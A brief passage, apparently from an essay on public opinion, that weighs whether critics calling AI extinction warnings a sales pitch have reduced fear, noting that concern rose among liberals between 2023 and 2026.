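There is weak evidence that calling the warnings a sales pitch or a distraction doesn't reduce fear much. Many of the critics who do so write for left-wing outlets such as Jacobin and The Intercept, yet concern about AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives. Perhaps few liberals had read these critics, or perhaps they had and were still afraid.
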